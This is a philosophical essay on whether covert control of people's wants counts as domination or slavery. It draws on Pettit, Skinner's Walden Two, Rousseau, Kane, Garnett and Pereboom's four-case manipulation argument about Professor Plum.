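Harbour, in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves Pettit with a dilemma. He must either concede that domination does not limit the freedom of people who regard it as consistent with their own best interests, or accept that people can be forced to be free, which he wants to avoid. The concession would be damaging because the contented slave, who thinks his master's rule is good for him, would count as free. But if the slave's opinion does not settle the matter, someone else must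 decide what his interests are, and could then override his protests and call him free. Harbour agrees with Pettit that domination is sometimes compatible with negative liberty, but concludes that neither side can account for the liberty people lose under domination.

Pettit's recent work suggests an answer. He now says that a hindrance can reduce a person's freedom even if the person welcomes it, and that "arbitrary" power means something like unchecked power. The contented slave is unfree because he has no check on his master, whatever he thinks of him. If a ruler forces a man to act for the man's own good, the man has no check on the ruler either, so the force does not free him.

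This works as long as we can tell whether someone has a real check on the power over them. Suppose the hypnotist's servant can cancel his hypnosis sessions whenever he likes. Like Rothbard's right to leave, this option is of little use to someone whose wants another person controls, and Pettit could say that it isn't a check. He would then have to ask where the servant's wishes came from, much as Christman does, and the definition of domination provides no way to do that.

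Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, defends the view that freedom is the absence of interference by denying that there could be a lucky slave, one whose master never interferes. He argues that slavery always involves interference, however kind the master, just as imprisonment does. Prison walls restrict a prisoner all day, even when he sits still, and a law restricts even people who never think of breaking it.

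The comparison with a wall fits slave law better than it fits the master. A wall would stop anyone who walked into it, but an exceptionally kind master would let his slave go, so only the law would stop the slave from leaving. Neither a wall nor slave law confines the hypnotist's servant, so Goldwater's argument could apply to him only if the planted wish itself counted as interference.

### Whether manipulation is interference or domination

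Pettit counts manipulation as interference, under the heading of misrepresentation. A manipulator, like a liar, can change how someone perceives or understands an option. Capasso builds on this in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, a study of websites that steer their users. She argues that manipulation is a kind of interference but not in itself domination. It becomes what Pettit calls "invasion" when the person being manipulated cannot control it, because it then combines interference with domination.

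A smoker might ask a hypnotist to put him off cigarettes, on the understanding that the treatment ends when the smoker says so. On Capasso's account, this hypnotist interferes with the smoker but does not dominate him. If the hypnotist secretly plants other wishes for his own benefit, he both interferes and dominates. If he could plant them whenever he liked, with nothing to deter him, he would dominate the smoker even if he never planted any. Capasso allows that people can also have control without personally supervising every influence on them, through public protections that deter covert influence or make it easy to detect and contest.

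Capasso puts hypnosis and brainwashing at the extreme end of manipulation, but "misrepresentation" is an odd name for what the wallet hypnotist does. His servant may know exactly what wages he could earn elsewhere and how to get there, and have no false beliefs about leaving, but still not want to go. Capasso's account of the effect fits him better. She says invasive manipulation displaces a person's will and transfers authorship of the decision to someone else. Republicans could add changing what a person wants to the list of ways to interfere, but they would then have to explain why an enthusiastic friend does not interfere in the same way, and to account for planners who shape people's wants from childhood.

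Critics complain that republicans find domination in too many places. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus knew nothing about the general, who never did anything to him, yet Pettit's theory seemed to imply that Gaus became freer when the general gave up the missiles. The republican theorist Frank Lovett avoids this implication by restricting domination to social relationships in which people take each other's likely reactions into account. But victims of covert control don't consider how the controller will react, so the restriction could exclude the hypnotist as well as the general. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects the restriction, partly because people can be dominated through manipulation they know nothing about, and accepts that the general threatens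 everyone's freedom. Republicans who want to condemn covert control should probably do the same, but they must then accept that a great many people are not fully free.

### Employees, spouses and slaves

If domination were enough for slavery, many people who are not usually considered slaves would be slaves. Pettit's examples of domination include an employee whose boss could fire him for speaking out at election time, and a wife whose husband has powers that law or custom denies to her. Like the lucky slave, both depend on someone else's continued goodwill, but Pettit does not say that either is a slave.

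He distinguishes between dominating someone in a particular choice and dominating them as a person, which means having power over their basic liberties. His examples include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house, obtaining material resources and making contracts. The employee may have to be careful about what he says, but he can still resign, move away and spend his wages. A wife whose husband can legally control her property and decide where she lives is much closer to the slave, who has no security in any of these choices.

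Someone can dominate the whole of another person's life without enslaving them. A guardian, for example, may have complete control over a confused old woman but use it only to look after her. Wendt's emphasis on ownership explains why she is not a slave, since a slaveholder treats the slave as a possession.

The hypnotist has power over all his servant's basic liberties, because the servant exercises them only as the hypnotist wishes. The hypnotist also lives off the servant's work and savings, as an owner might. These facts support calling the servant a slave, whereas the domination alone would not.

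A second hypnotist might have the same power over his neighbour and never use it. On Pettit's account he dominates the neighbour, who is to that extent unfree without knowing it. But the hypnotist has taken no work or money from him. Where the law made people property, the lucky slave was still a slave even if his master did nothing. The neighbour has no such legal status, and a court that defines slavery by the exercise of an owner's powers would have no reason to convict the hypnotist.

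## Walden Two: people trained to want what planners chose

The hypnotist in the earlier examples controls one grown man for his own profit. In his 1948 novel *Walden Two*, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined planners who shape the wants of a whole community from infancy, for everyone's good. About a thousand people live there in comfort, working four hours a day on average. Six unelected Planners govern them. The founder, Frazier, shows the place to visitors including Burris, a psychologist who narrates the novel, and Castle, a philosopher who objects to almost everything.

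### How the training works

Skinner studied how consequences shape behaviour, including what he called positive reinforcement, in which a reward that follows an action makes the action more frequent. In Walden Two, the staff use such methods to form character. Children live almost without frustration for their first few years. The staff then introduce annoyances in small, rising doses, as a doctor might immunise a patient, and finish the children's ethical training by the age of six.

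At three or four, each child receives a lollipop dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show. Children who haven't licked theirs may eat it later in the day. The staff ask the children to watch their own reactions while they look at the lollipops, then hide the lollipops and ask whether the children feel happier. The staff then start a game to teach them the value of distraction. When the exercise is repeated a day or so later, the children run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In a later exercise, the children wear the lollipops round their necks for hours and learn to ignore them.

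In another exercise, tired, hungry children come home from a long walk and must stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they pass the time with jokes and songs, but at a later stage they have to wait in silence. Later still, a coin toss decides which half of the group eats at once and which half waits another five minutes. Frazier says that any resentment is directed at luck and seldom at the children who won. He does not mention that this also keeps it away from the adults who arranged the toss.

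Castle calls all this sadistic tyranny. Frazier answers that the staff never use pain to suppress bad behaviour, and that these hardships are milder than the ones children meet by accident elsewhere. He wants people who can manage themselves, since no code of conduct could foresee every situation. But he warns his visitors that "the control always rests in the last analysis in the hands of society".

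Frazier nevertheless calls Walden Two the freest place on earth. Skinner has him say that its members are "doing what they want to do, not what they are forced to do", because the planners control their motives and wishes but not their final behaviour. Frazier argues that nobody revolts because nobody is restrained, and so "the question of freedom never arises".

Skinner was more guarded when he wrote in his own voice. In a passage the B. F. Skinner Foundation published as *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he said that people feel free when they act because of positive reinforcement, but are mistaken to think they are free. He thought this mistake was dangerous in practice because people who feel free do not try to escape or to control their controllers in return. In another extract from the foundation, he linked feeling free to doing what one wants, then asked why the person wants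 it.

### Rousseau's hidden master

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had described a similar method in 1762 in *Emile*, his book about the education of an imaginary boy. He advised the tutor to let the pupil always believe he was in charge, while the tutor actually was. The boy should do only what he wants, but want only what the tutor wants him to do. Rousseau wrote that subjection is most perfect when it keeps the appearance of freedom, because it then captures the will itself.

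One of Rousseau's illustrations is a spoiled boy who insisted on going out whenever he pleased. Rousseau let him go alone, but first arranged for neighbours and passers-by to make unkind remarks about him and for a friend to follow him unseen. The boy came home chastened, unaware that his tutor had staged the outing.

Rousseau held that people lose freedom by depending on other people's wills but not by depending on things, and that a child accepts necessity more easily than an order. His tutor therefore disguises his will as necessity. But if dependence on people harms freedom, disguising it does not remove the harm. The boy still depends on his tutor and has lost the chance to notice. Rousseau could reply that the tutor is raising the boy to govern himself as an adult. Frazier can say the same only if the members of Walden Two eventually gain some say over the people who trained them.

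### What Kane thinks the members lack

Walden Two is one of Robert Kane's main examples of covert control. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he contrasts this with constraining control, in which the controller makes people act against their wills, for instance by threatening them, and they know that he is doing so. Covert control works differently:

1. The controller wants another person to act in a certain way.
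2. He arranges the person's circumstances so that the person comes to want or intend what he has planned.
3. The person then acts willingly, and so does not feel thwarted.
4. In the most interesting cases, the person does not know about the control.

Frazier's methods fit the first three steps. They fit the fourth only partly, because he explains them freely to visitors and the children know they are doing exercises. But a child of four cannot understand what the exercises are for, and by the time she can, she already has the character they were meant to give her.

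Kane grants that people in this position have many freedoms worth having, since nobody coerces them and they can do what they want. But they lack free will, which he defines in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem* as the power to be the final source of at least some of one's purposes and to sustain them. To have it, a person must be responsible for whatever sufficiently explains her actions. If her character explains a choice, she must be partly responsible for her character through earlier choices. Those choices would need explaining too, so the chain could go back forever. Kane stops it with what he calls self-forming actions, choices that nothing in the past determined and through which people form their own characters. He accepts that Martin Luther may have been unable to do anything but break with Rome, but holds that Luther still acted of his own free will if earlier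 struggles and choices of this kind had made him that man.

Suppose a woman raised in Walden Two turns down a prize because she takes no pleasure in beating others. Her choice comes from her character, which comes from training she finished before she was seven. Kane would say that her purposes are not ultimately her own unless she later made some undetermined choice that helped form her character.

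This diagnosis also covers influences other than planners. Kane lists "behavioral engineers or hidden controllers" alongside God, fate, heredity and upbringing as possible sources of a person's will. A woman whose desires were equally modest because she happened to grow up in a remote village would lack free will for the same reason. Incompatibilists use this similarity to argue that no one would have free will if determinism were true. Kane explains what the members of Walden Two lack, but not why being shaped by a planner should be worse than being shaped by circumstances.

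### Why a planner might be worse than chance

Skinner thought being shaped by a planner was no worse than being shaped by accident. When Castle objects to the deliberate hardships, Frazier asks, "But what is the virtue of accident?" *Behavior control and design* (2012) opens with Skinner making the same challenge outside the novel. He complained that his critics could find only one thing wrong with Walden Two, which was that somebody "planned it that way". He said they would have held up the same society as a model if they had found it in a remote corner of the world, as a product of cultural evolution.

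Frazier is right that nobody can object to Walden Two simply because its members' wants have causes. Children raised without deliberate training also get their wants from somewhere, and he points out that accidental hardship makes a few of them brave and leaves many others cruel or frightened. Parents who could prevent this but refused because they preferred chance would be hard to defend.

But Skinner also assumes that if two upbringings produce the same kind of person, they leave that person equally free. Anyone who thinks freedom depends partly on people's relations to one another will reject this. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, applies that view of freedom to control over wants. He describes a kind of freedom called social autonomy, which consists in not being subject to "foreign wills". A drought or an inherited temperament may give a woman a certain wish, but it doesn't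 subject her to anyone's will.

Other people influence us constantly without subjecting us to their wills, so Garnett needs a test to tell the two apart. If A gets B to do something, A does not subject B to his will as long as B can understand what A intends and how he is pursuing it, and would not reject that intention on learning of it. Many donors are happy for a charity to play on their feelings, so the charity does not subject them to its will. A religious fundamentalist who hears atheist arguments under duress is subject to someone else's will even if the arguments are rational, because she rejects the attempt to change her mind. B's acceptance must not itself result from subjection, since otherwise a hypnotist could pass the test by hypnotizing people into approving of hypnosis.

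Garnett thinks subjection comes in degrees. It is greater the more strongly the person rejects the controller's intention, the more the influence raises the chance of the intended action, and the more specific the intention is. Getting someone to stay in a room, for example, subjects him more than getting him to stay in the country.

The point about likelihood answers Frazier's question about accident. Garnett draws on the philosopher Gideon Yaffe, who observed that a manipulator, unlike natural causes, keeps track of the result he wants. Frazier's staff do this. If a child has not learned a technique, they go back a little and try again, and Frazier boasts that "they all come over the barriers". Under accidental hardship, the same child might have turned out brave, bitter or timid. Yaffe concludes that manipulators take away people's options. Garnett disagrees with the wording, because people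 do not usually choose their basic motives as they choose between options, but he agrees that it matters how unlikely the manipulator has made it for them to turn out differently.

### Parents and teachers

Parents also shape their children's wants on purpose. Garnett mentions a parent who gives a child an aversion to throwing food at the table, which governs the child's behaviour far into the future. He accepts that adults remain to some degree subject to the people who raised them. He thinks the important question is whether they have enough independence for a good life, and he compares two imaginary schools to show how an education can leave them with too little. Indoctrination High teaches a fixed set of beliefs that its pupils will never question. Enlightened College teaches its beliefs provisionally and trains pupils to criticise them, so its teachers cannot predict what their former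 pupils will think.

Walden Two has something of both schools. Frazier favours "original inquiry wherever possible", rejects revealed truth and changes his methods when experiments go badly. But the planners have chosen which emotions to remove, including envy and any joy in another person's failure. They also treat history only as entertainment, so members have little to compare their society with. One member, Mrs Nash, who was twelve when the community began, cannot understand a question about jealousy.

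An open mind might not protect the members. Garnett notes that real indoctrinators need their subjects to hold rigid beliefs because they cannot foresee how a flexible mind will develop, whereas a manipulator with perfect foresight could let people think critically and still get the result he planned. Frazier does not have such foresight, but he is working towards it.

Garnett does not say how much subjection is too much. Strict, loving parents who set out to raise a pious and obedient daughter, and succeed, may subject her to their wills more than Frazier's staff would. Garnett would have to accept this, perhaps rightly.

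A harder problem is that if subjection depends on how strongly people reject the controller's intention, a thoroughly trained member of Walden Two is barely subject to the planners, because she does not reject their intention at all. Under Garnett's proviso about planted approval, her approval does not clear the planners, but the proviso does not settle how much rejection to imagine in its place. We could judge this for the hypnotist's servant from the opinions he held before he met the hypnotist, but someone whom planners have trained from infancy has no earlier opinions to go by.

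Skinner could also object that what he calls accident is largely the result of other people's intentions. Frazier says that society everywhere attacks the individual early and "enslaves him almost before he has tasted freedom". Parents, priests, schools and advertisers all want children to turn out in particular ways. The best answer is probably that they want different things, so no one person's plan prevails. That answer is more convincing for a large city than for a close-knit village.

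Some philosophers put less weight on the manipulator. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* contrasts theories that emphasise the manipulator with "bypassing" theories, which focus on whether someone acquired their attitudes in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their own mental life. Asking whether those capacities were bypassed is useful for adults, but a three-year-old has few of them to bypass, whether she lives in Walden Two or in an ordinary family.

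Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, doubts that anyone could install a whole set of values without doing damage. The manipulator would probably have to distort what people know, and the new values would conflict with attitudes they still held. If that happened in Walden Two, its members would be unfree for reasons that a compatibilist could readily accept. Skinner stipulates that the training works, although even Burris suspects that Frazier has not tested most of it and is relying on faith.

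### Whether the members are slaves

In the novel, the members are not slaves. Nobody sells them or lives off their work, and they can leave. The Planners serve limited terms, share the common life and must do some physical labour. Skinner regarded this sort of arrangement as a safeguard, and Time's *Skinner's Utopia* reports his proposal to balance control with "countercontrol" by making the controller a member of the group he controls. It is less clear that the members are free, because six people they did not elect have power over how they and their children grow up. Republicans would call that power domination.

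Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The right to leave protects members more than it protected the hypnotist's servant, because Frazier's lessons don't implant a wish to stay. But Burris supposes that members become loyal when they discover the fears and jealousies of the outside world, and Frazier agrees.

The members' satisfaction is also poor evidence that they benefit. Time asks who decides what counts as pleasure or reward in a society where planners can shape people without limit. Still, food, health and leisure are good for people by standards that Frazier did not invent, and the members have plenty of all three.

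Some Planners have not gone through the training. A Planner born in Walden Two would have stood in front of the soup like everyone else, but Frazier never did. He admits that he was driven by a wish to triumph over others, the same wish he trains out of the children.

Skinner's case against punishment also suggests a danger in control by reward. He told Time that the Nazi system had its own destruction built into it, because people whom you control by punishment are "out to get you". By the same reasoning, a planner who relies on rewards has little to fear from the people he controls, even if he exploits them. In an extract published by Education Week as *Walden Two* (1990), Frazier complains that democracy has no check against the despotism of the majority, but people raised to be content with their rulers would also be a poor check on them.

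Suppose the Planners move into a separate house, stop working and raise the members' working day from four hours to ten, while training the next generation to love long hours. Nobody is beaten or kept from leaving. The Planners now use the members' labour and live on the proceeds, and they do this by controlling what the members want, as the hypnotist does with his servant. The case for calling the members slaves would then be strong. It would be stronger if the staff retrained anyone who began to think of leaving, or if the Planners hired members out to a factory and trained them to go gladly.

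Other changes would make the members freer. The community could teach older children how their training worked, have them study objections like Castle's, and let adults vote to change the programme. Members would then have some control over the people who shape them, and Garnett would have less reason to call them unfree.

Or suppose that the Planners die, nobody replaces them, and parents keep up the lollipop and soup exercises out of habit. The children would grow up with much the same wants as those raised under the Planners. If none of their own choices had helped to form those wants, Kane would still say they lacked free will, but nobody would be left who could be their master.

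## Professor Plum: a killer whose reasoning was engineered

If the members of Walden Two are unfree, compatibilists can say with Sripada that the training must have damaged them. The philosopher Derk Pereboom tried to rule that answer out with an argument he first published in 1995 and has revised several times. In it, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Neuroscientists have arranged the murder, yet Plum meets every condition that leading compatibilists have set for acting freely. If he still does not act freely, those conditions are not enough.

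Pereboom uses "acting freely" to mean having the control over an action needed to deserve blame or praise for it. A slave who steals another slave's blanket may well have that control.

### The conditions Plum meets

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that freedom depends on how a person's desires fit together. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. In one of his examples, described in course notes from Pomona College, a doctor wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but does not want it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move you to act, so the doctor's desire to feel the craving is not one. Frankfurt thought that only beings with such volitions are persons.

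A smoker who wishes he could quit acts on a desire he rejects, while a smoker who is glad to have the desire and to act on it endorses it. Frankfurt later required the endorsement to be wholehearted, since people can also be divided about their second-order desires, the desires they have about their own desires. He did not require the desires to have any particular origin. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, points out that Frankfurt had accepted from the start that someone else might be responsible for a person's having free will.

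John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deliberating that is moderately responsive to reasons. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, and would at least sometimes act differently if given a strong enough reason. A man who cheats on his taxes passes this test if he would stop when the penalty doubled, while a compulsive hand-washer fails it if he would keep washing while the house burned down. Fischer and Ravizza also add a historical condition, but Pereboom aims his argument at compatibilist conditions of every kind.

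He also includes two older requirements, from Hume and Ayer, that the action fit the person's character and that no irresistible desire cause it. He takes another from the philosopher Jay Wallace, that the person be able to understand moral reasons and govern their behaviour by them. Plum meets every condition. He wants to kill White and wants that desire to move him. He is often selfish, so the murder is in character, and he could have resisted the desire. He might have spared her if he had stood to gain less, and he usually does the right thing when it requires little sacrifice.

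### Four versions of the murder

Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, works from the version in Pereboom's book *Living Without Free Will*. Plum commits the same murder in four cases:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a radio-like technology, directly producing his every state from moment to moment. Just before he starts to reason about his situation, they press buttons that make his reasoning selfish.
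2. Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, and in the circumstances he eventually meets, this makes the murder inevitable.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being, but strict training at home and in his community has made him weigh reasons in the same selfish way.
4. Plum has had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature ensure that he will reason selfishly and kill White.

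Most people feel that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and is responsible in Case 4. Pereboom thinks they cannot consistently believe both. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument in roughly this way:

1. In Case 1, Plum does not act freely and is not responsible for killing White.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 gives a principled reason to call Plum unfree in the earlier case and free in the later one.
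3. Therefore, in Case 4, Plum does not act freely and is not responsible for killing White.

Since the fourth Plum is an ordinary man, Pereboom extends the conclusion to everyone in a deterministic world and infers that compatibilism is false. He thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

The changes from one case to the next are small. Case 2 puts a delay between the neuroscientists' work and the murder. Case 3 replaces the neuroscientists with parents and neighbours, and in Case 4 nobody has designed Plum's character. Anyone who thinks, as Garnett does, that being subject to another person's will reduces freedom will think this last change matters. Pereboom replies that Plum would be no more responsible in Case 1 if a machine that had formed by chance had the same effect on his brain.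 That seems right, and it suggests that Plum can lack responsibility without a manipulator, although he would not then be under anyone's power.

De Marco and Cyr describe a separate difficulty for Pereboom's explanation in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Suppose there is a small, truly random chance that Plum will faint just before he decides, but he stays conscious and kills White. The past and the laws of nature no longer guarantee the murder, but he seems no more responsible than before. Pereboom could answer that a chance of fainting gives Plum no extra control. Philosophers have therefore built cases in which the manipulated person could have made a different choice. If that person still seems unfree, manipulation is a problem for incompatibilists who believe in free will, such as Kane, as well as for compatibilists.

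### Accepting that Plum acts freely

Compatibilists who take the hard line reject the first premise. They hold that if Plum meets all the conditions, he acts freely and is responsible for the murder, however strange his history.

Frankfurt took this view in its purest form. In a 2002 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he imagined a manipulator who gives someone an entirely new character. He held that the manipulated person is responsible for what he then does, because circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and it is "irrelevant" whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's designs.

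Cyr supports Frankfurt with Greg Egan's science fiction story *Reasons to Be Cheerful*. Brain damage leaves a man named Mark unable to feel pleasure. Doctors repair the damage with an artificial network modelled on the brains of about 4,000 dead men, and at first he enjoys everything. Software then lets him adjust his tastes, and he uses it to fall in love with a customer in the bookshop where he works. Mark worries that the choice was not really his, but decides that everyone has to build a life from what they inherit. Cyr argues that nobody controls the character they start with, so if people can ever become free, some must be able to act freely from a character they did not choose.

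That argument will not persuade Pereboom, who can agree about the starting point and still conclude that nobody ever becomes free. Mark also differs from Plum in a way that matters for servitude, because the 4,000 donors are dead and want nothing from him, and Mark has the controls.

Michael McKenna defends the hard line in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008) by taking the cases in reverse order, starting with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man. He argues that someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and should therefore be undecided. If none of the changes between cases makes a relevant difference, as Pereboom insists, that person should be undecided about Case 1 too. McKenna adds that people sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, as some new parents and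 religious converts report, and we still hold them responsible. He suspects that our reactions to Case 1 are unreliable because they developed in ordinary life, where people don't control each other by radio.

Pereboom answered in the same year that an inquirer who is undecided about Case 4 should be willing to learn from the other cases. We seldom notice the causes of ordinary decisions, but Case 1 makes the causes of Plum's decision obvious. If the inquirer then judges that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, he has a reason to think the same about Case 4. This is a good reply to someone who has no opinion about ordinary people, but it has less force against someone who is sure that ordinary murderers deserve blame, because that person can treat the certainty as evidence that Plum is responsible in Case 1. The order of the cases doesn't determine whether to give up that belief about ordinary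 murderers or the judgment that Plum is not responsible.

Other compatibilists try to make the hard line easier to accept by explaining why Plum seems less guilty than he is. Fischer has argued that Plum is responsible but not blameworthy. He later suggested that people who think a manipulated man is not responsible have instead noticed that he lacks autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility does not require. Montminy and Tinney, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss, hold that Plum deserves blame in Case 1 but less than usual, because doing the right thing was harder for him than for most people. Fischer's later suggestion is the most useful for thinking about slavery because, if he is right, someone can deserve blame for what he does while another person governs his life.

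### What the neuroscientists leave for Plum to do

Soft-line compatibilists agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, but think that something about the manipulation, not determinism, explains why. Sripada's surveys of ordinary people's judgments give this view some support. Soft-line compatibilists must still find a difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Demetriou, who now publishes as Kristin Mickelson, sees a conflict within the original Case 1. The neuroscientists directly produce all of Plum's states, but Plum is also supposed to regulate his own behaviour. If his own thoughts are enough to produce the murder and the neuroscientists only add a push he did not need, he has the control compatibilists require, and it is hard to see why he would not be to blame. If the neuroscientists override his thoughts, he does not regulate his behaviour, so he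 fails conditions that Pereboom says he meets.

Suppose instead that the neuroscientists produce exactly the thoughts that Plum would have had without them. McKenna had compared neuroscientists in this position to a prosthesis that carries signals from one part of Plum's mind to another. Demetriou thinks that whether Plum is still an agent, someone who does things rather than merely having things happen to him, depends on what makes the neuroscientists press the buttons. If each of Plum's thoughts causes them to produce the next one, they are an unusual part of his nervous system, and he is still an agent. If they decide for themselves each time, he is not an agent, even though his thoughts are the same.

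Plum's mental states are like the drawings in an animated film. When a cartoon cat sees a mouse and chases it, the animator draws both events, and the first drawing does not cause the second. In an ordinary brain, one state helps to cause the next, but the neuroscientists produce each of Plum's states separately. His selfish thoughts come before his decision to kill White but do not cause it.

Pereboom had replied to a related objection by arguing that Plum's mental states could be exactly like those of someone nobody manipulates. Demetriou accepts this but denies that it makes Plum an agent. Two men could have the same experiences in the same order while only one of them was thinking anything through. Most incompatibilists should agree with her, since they also believe a person must contribute something to his own decisions.

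Her argument against Case 2 is weaker. She argues that Pereboom changed only the timing, so she reads the program as dictating each of Plum's states in turn, as the neuroscientists did. But the program could be the character Plum starts with, and his thoughts would then cause his decisions in the normal way. Demetriou admits that her objection does not apply to this version. She calls it a new argument, based on creating someone and releasing him, and is inclined to take the hard line about it.

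### A single press of a button

Pereboom responded to such criticism by changing Case 1. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) quotes his 2014 version, in which the neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any time but do so only once. Just before Plum begins to reason, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise. A 2024 version replaces the radio technology with optogenetics, a method of controlling brain cells with light.

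Pereboom argues that this Plum is still an agent by comparing him to a sports fan whose home team has lost the big game. The disappointment brings out the fan's worst traits, and he does something reprehensible. He did not choose to be disappointed, but he still acts, and most people would hold him responsible.

The revision answers Demetriou's objection, because Plum's own thoughts now lead to his decision once the neuroscientists have pressed the button. But it also makes the first premise less certain, because the more Plum resembles the fan, the more tempting it is to judge them alike. We may be sure that a man is not responsible when others produce his every thought, but less sure when they only make him more selfish for an afternoon and he makes the decision himself.

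Buckareff argues that even the revised Plum does not act intentionally when he decides. He relies on an example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and then produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist controls whether it moves, so many philosophers deny that the man moved it. In Buckareff's view, Plum's decision has the same problem. Plum sets out to make up his mind, and other people guide the process to the result they want. In Case 4, natural causes determine the decision, but no second agent takes over.

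Buckareff distinguishes the neuroscientists from a device that replaces damaged brain tissue and lets a patient make decisions again. The device has no aims of its own, and in effect it becomes a new part of the patient's brain. The distinction is sensible, but his comparison with Peacocke's neurophysiologist fits the original Case 1 better than the revised one. Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces each movement, while Pereboom's neuroscientists press one button and do nothing more. The neuroscientists ensure the result, but so do the programmers in Case 2, and Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation.

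Turyn makes the more modest claim that the neuroscientists partly "mask" Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons. In the philosophy of dispositions, a mask keeps an object's tendency from taking effect but does not remove it. A glass packed in polystyrene is still fragile but will not break if dropped. Similarly, a handcuffed paramedic still has the ability to save someone who is choking but cannot use it, and nobody blames him for failing. Masking comes in degrees, since thin wrapping protects a glass less than thick wrapping does.

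Although Plum makes a decision, Turyn argues that the neuroscientists reduce the part his own ability plays in it and supply a substitute. Turyn compares this to a case in which a man who hates the sound of polystyrene stamps on any package he hears fall. The glass inside breaks when dropped, as fragile things do, but it breaks because he stamped on it. Similarly, a strong current might carry a swimmer along the route he meant to swim. Determinism does not reduce or replace abilities in this way. If it did, every glass that survived a fall in a deterministic world would have something masking its fragility.

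The sports fan is a problem for Turyn because disappointment seems to mask the fan's abilities too. Turyn replies that the fan could have foreseen his reaction and taken precautions, as a drunk driver could have, or else that he deserves somewhat less blame than a calm person would. Plum had no warning. This is plausible, but if the mask only reduces Plum's part in the decision, he should still deserve some blame, and Pereboom's readers are supposed to feel that he deserves none.

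Turyn also accepts that Plum is responsible in Case 2. The programmers gave him his abilities, but nothing interferes with his use of them. For Turyn, whether the programmers are still interfering when Plum acts matters more than whether they designed him. Demetriou takes the same view when she considers the version in which the programmers release him.

### Puppets and programs

Frankfurt had drawn a similar distinction in a 1975 paper, which McKenna counts among the defences of compatibilism without a historical condition. He imagined a controller with complete power over a man's brain, who could use that power in two ways. The controller might produce each of the man's thoughts and movements by a separate intervention. Frankfurt compared this man to a marionette and held that he is not a person at all, because nothing in him connects one moment of his life with the next. Or the controller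 might give the man a stable character, or program, and then rarely or never change it. The man would respond to events out of that character, and Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that he could act freely and be responsible.

Total control may make someone a puppet rather than a slave. A slaveholder uses another person's ability to understand a task and carry it out, whereas a puppeteer does all the work himself. If the neuroscientists built Plum and have produced every one of his states since, they killed White themselves, using Plum as a tool. The 1926 definition of slavery requires a person over whom someone exercises an owner's powers, and if Frankfurt is right, Plum is not a person and so cannot be a slave under that definition.

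This conclusion is safest if Plum has always been a puppet. Suppose instead that he was an ordinary professor until the neuroscientists took him over. A patient under anaesthetic cannot act, but she is still a person, and a surgeon who sold her would be selling a person. Plum might still be a person too, particularly if he would recover when the signals stopped. The neuroscientists would then control a person's body, and a court might well find that they were exercising an owner's powers over him. It would still be misleading to say that he served them willingly, because he would not be doing anything.

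Complete control therefore does not make someone the most complete slave. The more a controller can decide what a servant wants, the more the servant resembles a possession, until the control is so great that no person is left to serve. The hypnotist stays well short of that point. He plants the wish to keep house, but his servant works out what to cook, notices that the coal is running low and argues with the grocer about the bill. A controller who wants useful work has good reason to leave these abilities alone, because without them he would have to do the thinking himself.

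The hypnotist's servant is therefore closer to Frankfurt's man with a program than to the marionette, although the hypnotist returns now and then to adjust him. Frankfurt did not say how often a controller could adjust a man before he became a puppet. The extent of each change probably matters too, since a yearly session that replaced everything the servant cared about might disrupt the continuity of his life more than a weekly one that renewed his liking for housework.

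The Plum of the revised Case 1 is an agent too, but he is not obviously a slave. The neuroscientists use him for one murder and otherwise leave him alone. They dominate him on Pettit's account, but to enslave him they would have to use their power more as an owner does, perhaps by having him work for them every day or by renting out access to the button.

### If nobody acts freely

Suppose Pereboom is right. In a deterministic world, a slaveholder decides to buy a man and the man decides to run away. Causes beyond their control determine both decisions, so neither acts freely in Pereboom's sense. Everyone else in that world lacks this freedom too, so lacking it cannot be what makes the man a slave.

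Rejecting determinism would not change this for Pereboom. According to the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks people might have the necessary control if they could cause decisions as agents, without earlier events determining them, but that our best physical theories leave no room for this. He concludes that nobody has this kind of free will. He also argues that people could live well without it and that giving up the belief in it might do some good. It would be odd to say this about slavery, which is bad for the slave whatever anyone believes about free will.

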